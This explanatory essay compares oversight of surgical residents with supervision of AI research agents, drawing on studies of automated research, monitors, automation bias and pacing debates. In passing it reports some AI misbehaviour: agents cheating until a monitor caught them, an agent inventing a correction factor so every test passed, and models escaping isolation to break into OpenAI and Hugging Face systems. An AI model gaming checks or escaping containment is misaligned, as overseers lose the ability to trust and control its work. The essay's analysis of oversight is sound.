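The same kind of restriction did far less harm in another trial. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and could create training examples but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. How much a restriction harms an AI researcher's results apparently depends on whether it still allows a good solution, which a supervisor may not know in advance.

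### The contest with human researchers

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed one. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But both figures are averages, the first over the agents' final results in several runs and the second over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

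The people were also at a serious disadvantage. They had up to eight hours to write a proposal and never saw how it performed, so they could not improve it. The agents tested about 150 methods for each behaviour and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was.

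Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers, which makes a wide search by agents attractive even if each attempt is worse than a person's.

### Research without a score

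In both Anthropic studies, the agents had a numerical measure to improve. Scientists often have no such measure, and an agent without one may drift towards questions that are easy to answer. Du and Chung (2026) studied this in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, using Station, a simulated research community where six agents choose their own topics, run experiments and publish papers for one another. They gave the agents the main questions from three recent AI papers, withheld the answers, and counted how many of each paper's findings the agents rediscovered.

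Du and Chung added a supervising AI agent. Every other agent had to send it a research proposal and stick to it for at least 60 of the run's 300 rounds. The supervisor checked on progress and refused nearly all requests to change topic, but it was instructed not to suggest directions or technical fixes. The agents also stopped every 50 rounds to review their own work as an outside expert might.

One task asked how a game-playing AI plans its moves in a box-pushing puzzle. Agents with the supervisor and the reviews rediscovered 75.8% of the original findings (about 8.3 of 11), compared with 57.9% (about 6.4) for agents without them, averaged over three runs of each kind. The biggest drop without them was in experiments that built on earlier results. Agents with the supervisor and the reviews also worked on a project for longer, averaging 67 rounds instead of 55.5.

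Because Du and Chung removed both additions together, it is unclear how much the supervisor contributed. The result is also only indirect evidence about human supervision, since no human took part during the runs. GPT-5.5 wrote every self-review, even for agents that normally ran on other models, and some of the prompts asked it for new ideas or a detailed plan, so part of the gain may have come from those suggestions.

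Even so, the result is compatible with the failure of the fixed workflow in April. Wen's fixed sequence let agents choose their ideas but constrained how they tested them, whereas Station's supervisor let an agent decide how to investigate a question but limited how soon it could give up.

### When an expert steps in

The clearest case for having humans direct the method comes from physics. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising Claude Code, a programming agent, for 12 working days while it built software to predict how galaxies cluster. The agent solved 10 of the 15 recorded problems alone by comparing its output with that of an established program. But it spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions adjusting numbers inside a design that could not represent the physics.

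Nguyen first asked the agent in general terms to reconsider its design, but it defended the design and continued with it. Nguyen then explained that one smoothing effect in the galaxy pattern depends on the direction of view, and proposed a different design. The agent built it in a single session, and errors in the six affected outputs fell from 8–86% to 1–2%.

Nguyen intervened only when the agent was stuck, and acknowledges that the study therefore had little chance of detecting an intervention that made things worse. The hands-off approach also wasted sessions. Nguyen now recommends calling in a person after five to ten sessions without progress, which would have exposed the problem at about session 30 instead of session 56.

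General encouragement worked better in *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for finding out how AI models reach their answers. Its research agent received 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours, many of them practical, such as restarting it or speeding up its test program. When it stalled on small adjustments, the researchers told it to try radical approaches, and it came up with a new one that worked. They also encouraged it to try a specific method that it had already considered and put aside, but that method did not help. A specific suggestion probably helps most when the expert knows something the agent has overlooked, as Nguyen did.

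People can also help by giving an agent more freedom. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent design an image-recognition system through about 100 experiments over ten weeks. The agent reached a plateau where only six of 29 ideas helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The researchers then gave it access to published research and permission to change the code. The share of its experiments that altered the code rose from 5% to 76%, and the system's best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%.

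Safdar and Saadeldin think their own rules made the agent too cautious. It could keep a change only if the result immediately beat the best so far, so it could never accept a temporary setback on the way to a better design. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by running the agent without that rule.

Other reports of successful intervention are less substantial. In *RSI-Master* (2026), expert guidance raised a stalled system's score on a 30-question mathematics competition from 23.33% to 26.67%, equivalent to one more correct answer. *PaperClaw* (2026) reports a quality score of 7.0 for each of two completed runs on different topics, one with human steering and one without. An unsteered draft that had stalled before producing any results scored 3.0.

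A stalled system may also recover without help, so an improvement after a person steps in may not be due to that person. Of these case studies, only *RSI-Master* let the original run continue for comparison, and that run stayed at 23.33% for the rest of its 12 hours.

### Choosing problems and checking results

People chose the problem in all of these experiments, and in the Anthropic studies they also chose how to measure success. The choice of measure mattered more than any of the experts' ideas. When one of Chen's teams worked on a single test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On one related test it closed 2.0% of the gap, and on another the model got worse (−11.9%). The researchers had anticipated this problem, so the agents' normal task used three to five tests at once.

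Agents seem to be weaker at choosing questions for themselves. An author of the original paper on the box-pushing puzzle rated 24 of the Station agents' proposals that went beyond its findings. The author gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 out of 5 and felt that they dwelt on minor details. This is one person's judgment, and authors may prefer questions like their own, but other studies suggest the same weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, according to the papers' authors. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study of finding relevant records in a telecoms company, agents preferred making small adjustments to changing the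 overall design and often needed human "babysitting".

One response is to ask for human judgment only at the most important points. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system with seven levels of human involvement, from none to approval of every step, and argues that human expertise is most valuable at a few decisions, such as choosing a hypothesis and checking the design of an experiment. The poor results of prescribed workflows are consistent with this argument, but Nguyen's agent went wrong in the middle of the work, where a fixed checkpoint might have missed the problem.

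Reviewing an agent's results restricts it less than directing its method, because it can still try any approach. After the redesign of the galaxy software, two outputs were still slightly wrong. The agent searched for a correction factor that would make every test pass and settled on 0.27, which a purely automatic check would have accepted. Nguyen asked what the number corresponded to in the theory. It had no basis there, and would have given wrong predictions under other assumptions about the universe. Within an hour, the agent had replaced it with a correct formula that needed no adjustable number.

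In Chen's study, an AI monitor had to approve the code for each method before training began. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and none of these became a reported result. The researchers did not run the agents without the monitor, so it is unknown how much time the review added or how many good ideas it wrongly rejected.

Agents' work is harder to review when a task has no score to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI safety research contains many such tasks, and that agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. Agents also have the most trouble choosing a good direction on these tasks, so a supervisor cannot leave the agents alone and rely on checking the final report.

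Outside reviewers often lack the material to check even ordinary results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random starting values or records of the work that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. The code alone shows a reviewer how a system works, but not whether its best result was typical or the luckiest of many attempts.

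## Whether AI researchers improve by working unsupervised

The case for giving residents independence is that operating should make them better surgeons. An AI researcher does not usually improve this way, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and normally leaves fixed afterwards. The nine agents in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment did 800 hours of research, and the weights of the model behind them did not change.

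An AI researcher's work can still lead to improvement in three ways. The developer can train the model on the results, the system can keep notes for later tasks, and people can learn how far to trust it. Human review supplies much of the feedback for all three, but directing the system closely can hinder them.

### Training on the results of its own work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The best-known success without human examples is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Earlier versions of AlphaGo started by imitating expert players, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played only against itself.

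Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which usually led to a better move than the network's first guess. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. Training then moved the network's first guesses closer to the simulations' results, and its forecasts of the winner closer to the actual outcome. The next games used this better network, and the simulations improved on its guesses in turn.

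After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days beat a stronger predecessor 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse.

This worked because the win signal measured exactly what the program was meant to achieve and took almost no computation, so nobody had to check the games. If the network overrated a certain kind of position, the program lost games from there and training corrected the mistake. If a faulty referee had sometimes given the game to whoever captured more stones, the program would have learned to chase captures, and further practice would have strengthened the habit.

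Some problems in mathematics and programming have a similar signal. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on problems whose answers software could check, without first showing it examples of human reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, because the reward was mostly for getting the answer right. DeepSeek used curated examples to fix this in the version it released for general use.

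Most research questions have no such answer key. The team of Anthropic's agents that worked on a single safety test made little or no progress on related ones. Those agents were improving other models, but training an AI researcher on scores from a single test could make its habits just as narrow. When there is no answer key, a human reviewer who rejects a misleading result provides the feedback that the rules provide in Go.

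Records of people working with AI systems contain some of this information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test built on 129 moments when one of the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn during an open-ended investigation. Anthropic showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model with access to the session's outcome rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the human's next step was good, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A developer could use such moments for training as well as testing, but only because a person was there and someone recorded what happened next.

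The improvement between November and April also came from a newer model. Newer models were likewise the source of the gains in Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up a small training program, where the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Neither result shows a model improving through its own unsupervised work.

Close direction could weaken this kind of learning, because an agent that must always use one method produces no evidence of how the alternatives would have done. Lessons from training, good or bad, also spread more widely than those from a resident's experience, because every copy of the new model has them.

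### Notes that carry over between tasks

An agent can also improve while its weights stay fixed. After a task, it writes down what worked and what failed, and the software adds the relevant notes to the agent's instructions for the next task.

Suzgun and colleagues tested this in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025). One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 10% of the puzzles without notes. When it could keep notes, it wrote a short program that tries the possible combinations, saved it and reused it, and solved 99%. Nobody told the model which answers were right. The model did improve from experience, but this task made that unusually easy, because a single program solves every puzzle and a proposed solution is simple to check.

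Notes can also preserve mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that agents tended to copy what they had done in similar past tasks, including their errors. Choosing which records to add and which to delete improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over saving everything. This requires knowing which past attempts were good, so an agent working without supervision needs another reliable way to check them.

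An AI system that writes many papers is not necessarily learning. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, studied an autonomous system called FARS, which wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours. Its later papers covered topics that the earlier ones had barely touched. But in the 103 papers they analysed, the same weaknesses recurred, such as poor comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and too little statistical checking. An automated reviewer had assessed the papers, and Pal and Mueller warn that such reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they assess.

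Unlike attendings, supervisors can read an agent's notes and delete a bad lesson before the agent uses it again. They could also stop the agent from improving through its notes, either by erasing them between tasks or by dictating every step, which would leave the agent little of its own to record.

### What people learn about its reliability

Attendings give residents more independence after seeing them do well, and people can treat an AI researcher the same way. With the AI, this is closer to entrustment than to growth, because the system stays the same while its users learn which tasks they can hand over and which they have to check.

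According to Anthropic, the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude fell steadily for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting as successes only those that needed no corrections. Improvements in the models are probably the main reason for the rise, but people also make fewer corrections when they check less carefully.

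People learn nothing about an AI agent's reliability from its unsupervised work unless someone checks that work afterwards. A person who corrects every plan before the agent runs it also never finds out whether the agent would have noticed the problem. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies record how much oversight each piece of AI-generated work received and later count the defects at each level. This would be valuable, but it has the same weakness as the comparisons of supervised and unsupervised residents. Staff presumably look hardest at the riskiest work, so closely supervised work could have more defects. Companies could avoid this by randomly choosing some of the work to check.

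People are also poor at learning how reliable a system is. The health-technology publication DHInsights describes experiments in which doctors failed to notice an AI system's classification errors, even when they saw contradicting evidence. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment, but the doctors did not realise it was useless. They did no better than members of the public did in an earlier study.

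What people learn about an AI researcher's reliability can also go out of date. A resident's good record is still evidence of their skill a year later, but a company may replace its model within months, and the new one may make different mistakes.

### Supervised AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that AI companies report how much of their research and development is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

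The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" is one step below full autonomy and means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, with AI and people working together, and none was fully autonomous.

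Anthropic's models therefore estimated how much work Anthropic's models do. The company plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. Even if the estimate is right, it measures only how much work people have handed over. It could rise because the models improved, staff came to trust them more, or staff were in a hurry.

Software does most of the routine monitoring. One system checks each agent's actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 actions. Another system reads records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. These figures do not show how many harmful actions the monitors missed. The blocking system looks for dangerous behaviour, but an agent can draw a false conclusion from an experiment without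 doing anything dangerous. Catching such errors is mostly up to the staff who use the results.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. They distinguish this gap from an organisation's capacity for oversight, because a company may have the experts and tools it needs but not use them, to save time or money.

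Suppose 100 changes to a company's code need careful reading each day and its staff read 80, leaving a gap of 20. If AI agents double the number of changes and the staff read no faster, the gap grows to 120. It could shrink if the agents made fewer mistakes, automated reviewers did some of the reading, or the agents freed staff from other work so that they could read more.

Both kinds of change are happening at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and *When AI builds itself* reports that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic tested it on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful but incomplete addition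 to human review.

Some effects of automation on the gap are harder to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI systems' extensive records could make their work easier to audit than human work. But AI-generated research may be harder for people to understand, and faster progress could raise the stakes of each decision while leaving less time to make it.

### How many errors reviewers catch

A person who reviews an AI system's work may miss its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested surgeons for it in a 2026 experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* and summarised in STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026). Nineteen surgeons looked at still images from robotic gallbladder removals, with suggested incisions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers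 had prepared the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of correct ones.

The surgeons' overall accuracy was 65.4%, which implies that about 160 suggestions were correct. Accepting every suggestion would have been right 69% of the time, so by this measure their review made the results slightly worse. They rejected 28 wrong incisions, but also about 37 good ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile in an operation, where a wrong cut can injure the patient and rejecting a good suggestion may cause only a short delay. The surgeons were judging still images with no patient at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. In a real operation, they would also have had movement and touch to guide them.

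Radiologists in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were even more easily misled. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
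|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that is wrong a quarter of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of getting its first ten cases right. Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced group followed the system's wrong answers often enough to get more than half of those cases wrong.

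Other studies found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts did better overall with AI help, and wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. That rate counts only cases where the expert had first been right, which may be why it is so low. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer may also protect against bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks like those in their jobs. The strongest evidence tended to come from studies of paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

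Effort and incentives also affect whether people catch an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which people answered difficult questions and the AI's advice was always wrong. Those with access to the advice were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors reduced the problem but did not remove it.

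People who review AI research are usually experts who care about the result, which should help. But checking an experiment can take hours, while a radiologist can recheck a mammogram in a minute. An agent's report may also contain no obvious mistake. For example, the correction factor in the galaxy-clustering software made every test pass, and a reviewer who did not know the theory would probably have accepted it.

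### When the supervisor loses practice

Surgical educators worry that residents will not develop their attendings' skills. When an AI does the research, the person supervising it may lose skills or never acquire them. Chan and colleagues list this as one way the oversight gap could grow, because people who no longer write the code or run the experiments may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

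The best-known evidence that experts can lose skills this way is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial intelligence is there "falling asleep" the brain* (Williams, 2026) describes the study's 19 doctors as experts who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without the system in the three months afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

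The study was observational, as 虎嗅网's *AI时代，我们正在把判断外包* (2026) points out, so something other than the AI system may have caused the fall. The patients may have differed, and the doctors were busier, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period (648 of them without the system) compared with 795 in the earlier one. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the system was off. Losing either skill or attention would be bad for patients, but attention should be easier to restore.

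Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers wrote code with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, they scored 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a person needs most when reviewing an AI system's code.

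How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked follow-up questions about the code it gave them, tended to score 65% or more, while those who left the work to it scored below 40%. The groups were small, and people chose their own approach, so keener learners may simply have asked more questions. The quiz also came right after a single short task, so it did not test whether the gap would last or whether the programmers would have caught up with more practice.

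Neither study involved people supervising AI researchers, but Anthropic's staff describe something similar. One employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are individual remarks that the company chose to publish, and they do not measure skill.

Expertise still affects how much people get out of AI systems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 programming sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Many of these people presumably gained their knowledge by doing the work themselves, before an AI system could do it for them.

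*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing whether surgical trainees who learn with AI guidance still perform well after the guidance is removed. Companies could similarly test the people who supervise AI researchers by occasionally asking them to run an experiment or find a planted error without help.

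## Ways of weighing supervision against growth

Giving a resident more independence makes sense if it prevents more harm to later patients than it causes to current ones. A short calculation shows how large the later benefit has to be, but it does not settle whether current patients should have to take the risk.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a resident does *n* operations independently instead of under close supervision, and each carries an extra risk *d* of a serious complication. On average, this causes *nd* extra complications. Suppose also that the experience makes the surgeon safer for the first *k* operations after training, after which closely supervised graduates catch up. Independence prevents more complications than it causes if it lowers the complication rate in those *k* operations by more than *nd*/*k*.

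In a hypothetical case, a resident performs 50 independent operations, each with an extra complication risk of 1 percentage point, and then 600 operations in early practice. The first 50 patients would have, on average, a total of 0.5 extra complications (50 × 0.01). To offset this, the complication rate among the later patients would have to fall by about 0.08 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 600), or one complication per 1,200 patients. Both sides of the comparison have to count the same outcome. Weighing extra wound infections in training against deaths prevented later requires first deciding how many infections are as bad as a death.

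A benefit this small would be very hard to detect. If closely supervised graduates had a complication rate of 5%, a study would need more than a million operations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.08 percentage points. Kelz and colleagues' confidence interval included a rise of about 0.3 percentage points in new surgeons' relative death rate, which is more than three times the size of that fall. A national study could therefore find no difference between two ways of training even if one was better for patients overall.

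The extra risk in training is also uncertain. Using a model, Kashner and colleagues estimated that the risk of complications was about 0.65 percentage points higher when attendings did not scrub in, which would lower the break-even benefit to about 0.05 points. If independence adds no risk in a routine hernia repair, no later benefit is needed to justify it.

The calculation also ignores that every surgeon has to operate independently for the first time at some point. If the danger comes from being new to operating independently, a resident who never does so in training takes the same risk into practice, where no attending is watching. In the example, 50 risky operations would cause half a complication whether they took place in training or early in practice, but an attending who can step in should make the training cases safer. This is a good argument for some independence before graduation,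 but it is weaker if further supervised practice, such as a fellowship, would remove the danger anyway.

The right balance between supervision and growth can also change as a resident repeats an operation. A resident's fortieth independent hernia repair probably teaches less than the fourth, so even if a programme is right to allow the first 20, allowing 100 would probably be less than five times as useful.

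### The patient who takes the risk

Even if independence does more good in total, the patient who takes the extra risk is not one of the 600 who may benefit. *How Should Risk Be Communicated to Patients* (Bobel and Cleary, 2023) discusses an invented case in which an attending hands a fourth-year resident the controls of a surgical robot and tells her to sew in the mesh for a hernia repair. She has sewn in only part of such a mesh before and has not finished her simulator training, and she wonders what to tell the patient.

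Bobel and Cleary write that if a resident's participation makes the outcome worse, the attending has failed in the duty not to harm the patient. Taken strictly, this rules out any extra risk, however many later patients would gain. They avoid the conflict by citing evidence that residents' participation does not worsen outcomes, and by trusting an attending who knows the resident well to judge what the resident can do. But studies of participation don't show that letting residents operate independently is free of risk.

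One reply to the objection is that patients can consent. Bobel and Cleary want attendings to explain residents' roles before surgery, which surgeons used to neglect. They think assigning every step to a named person in advance is impractical, because the plan often changes during the operation. When it does, usually the operation is harder than expected and the resident does less. A patient who agreed to a larger role for the resident would presumably accept a smaller one. In their example, though, the resident's role may have grown while the patient was asleep, so the conversation before surgery would have to cover the most the resident might do.

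Consent is also less meaningful when the patient has no real alternative. Someone who would have to wait months or travel to another city for an attending-only operation may agree reluctantly. If confident patients refuse and others don't feel able to, the others bear the risk.

Another reply is that today's patients have skilled attendings because earlier patients let those attendings learn on them, so it seems fair for today's patients to do the same for the next generation. This argument is strongest when the burden is spread widely, and weak if residents practise mainly on poorer patients while wealthier ones get the attending, or if the patients taking the risk are too old to benefit much from the surgeons they help to train.

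Hospitals also have a duty to train surgeons, because future patients will need them. That duty belongs to the profession, not the patient, so hospitals must reduce the extra risk as far as they can, by choosing suitable cases and keeping help close, before they ask a patient to accept what remains.

### How the power to overrule affects initiative

Economists have studied a similar trade-off inside companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each work to find out which project is best, and they may prefer different ones. The superior picks the project she prefers if she has learned enough, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal.

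The subordinate's effort therefore affects the choice only when the superior is uninformed. If the superior informs herself 80% of the time, the subordinate's work can matter in at most 20% of cases, compared with 70% if she informs herself 30% of the time. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, and the company loses some good proposals. Delegating the decision restores the incentive, but then the superior can't stop a choice that suits the subordinate and harms the company, so delegation works best when the two want similar things.

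Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior can also encourage initiative by having too much to do. She keeps the right to overrule her subordinates but can't check everything, so they know that their decisions will often stand. An attending covering two operating rooms is in a similar position, although hospitals have restricted the practice for good reasons.

An attending who watches every step is almost always informed, so the resident may stop planning ahead. The theory fits surgery only partly, because it concerns effort on the decision at hand. Residents have their own reasons to learn, and may plan carefully even if they expect the attending to take over. Still, the theory suggests that if an attending wants a resident to think, the resident has to believe her promise not to interfere.

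The loss of initiative has no obvious equivalent for an AI researcher working on a single task. Its effort depends on its training, instructions and computing budget, and there is little reason to expect it to try less because a person might reject its plan. Over many rounds of training, however, rewarding plans that reviewers approve could teach a model to propose what reviewers already like. The risk of losing control applies in full, since a developer cannot be sure that a model's aims match the developer's.

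### Changing the calculation for AI researchers

The break-even calculation treats each operation as a separate risk, but copies of one AI model are likely to share its faults. Suppose 50 residents each have an independent 1% chance of making a certain mistake. There is about a 39% chance that at least one makes it, and practically no chance that all 50 do. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that 50 copies of a model share a fault that causes the mistake. Then there is a 1% chance that all 50 make it and a 99% chance that none does. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the second risk is easier to overlook beforehand and much worse when it happens.

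Asking one copy of an AI model to check another gives little protection against a fault they share. But a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once, which no residency programme can do with its graduates, so it is worth examining a small share of the work very thoroughly.

An AI researcher's mistake can also spread beyond its own experiment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a cybersecurity test in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target that company.

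Even a small chance of a serious accident can outweigh the time saved by skipping review. Suppose that leaving 50 experiments unreviewed saves 50 hours of staff time, and that the ordinary mistakes this lets through waste 20 hours. The company gains 30 hours, or 0.6 per experiment. Suppose there is also a small chance of an accident that would take a million hours to put right. Skipping the review is then worthwhile only if that chance is below about one in 1.7 million per experiment. To be 95% confident of this from its record alone, the company would need about five million experiments without an accident, and future experiments would have to resemble past ones.

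If the company instead isolates its agents well enough that the worst accident loses 1,000 hours of work, it can tolerate about a one in 1,700 chance of an accident per experiment. About 5,000 experiments without an accident would be enough to show that the risk is that low. Containment therefore does more to justify independence than a good record can. For irreversible harm, such as a dangerous model escaping for good, no realistic record would be long enough.

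The benefits also differ. Letting an AI researcher work independently mainly speeds up research and helps people learn how reliable it is, unless the developer trains it on its results or it keeps notes.

Faster research is not always a benefit either. Chan and colleagues argue that automation could speed up work on AI's capabilities more than on its safety, partly because safety is harder to measure. Staff whom automation frees for oversight could also use the time to advance capabilities, which would create more to oversee. Chan and colleagues do not say how much oversight is right, because organisations would weigh safety against productivity differently.

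### How fast AI research should go

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts delay itself as a harm. He compares building AI far more capable than people to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and the medicine that such AI could develop would raise this to 1,400. If launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

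Bostrom then considers waiting while the technology gets safer. On his assumptions, about one person in 40 dies in each year of delay. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% today, waiting a year raises life expectancy only if it reduces the risk to about 18% or less. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can make the fastest safety progress once they can study the real system. He also argues that the length of the pause should depend on the results of safety tests.

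Bostrom's model counts a 97% chance that everyone dies as about the same as the certain death of 97% of people in exchange for very long lives for the rest, a trade few would accept. A heart patient chooses the operation and takes the risk for his own benefit, but with AI, as with surgery by residents, some people would take risks mainly for others. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick would gain from an earlier launch and the young from a later one. He leaves out the interests of future generations and warns that his analysis does not by itself support particular policies.

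Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he expects great benefits from it. But he wants companies to slow down, and proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. The laws would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the most advanced models progress.

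The speed limit applies most directly to AI researchers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, but that Anthropic will wait 14 days. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to move staff to security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Earlier in November, the evaluation organisation METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

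Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of models before AI becomes extremely dangerous. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days for the waits Amodei recommended. Häggström, a mathematician who wants the race to stop altogether, also rejects Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race, even if it also encourages them to be more careful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether AI companies should regulate themselves at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

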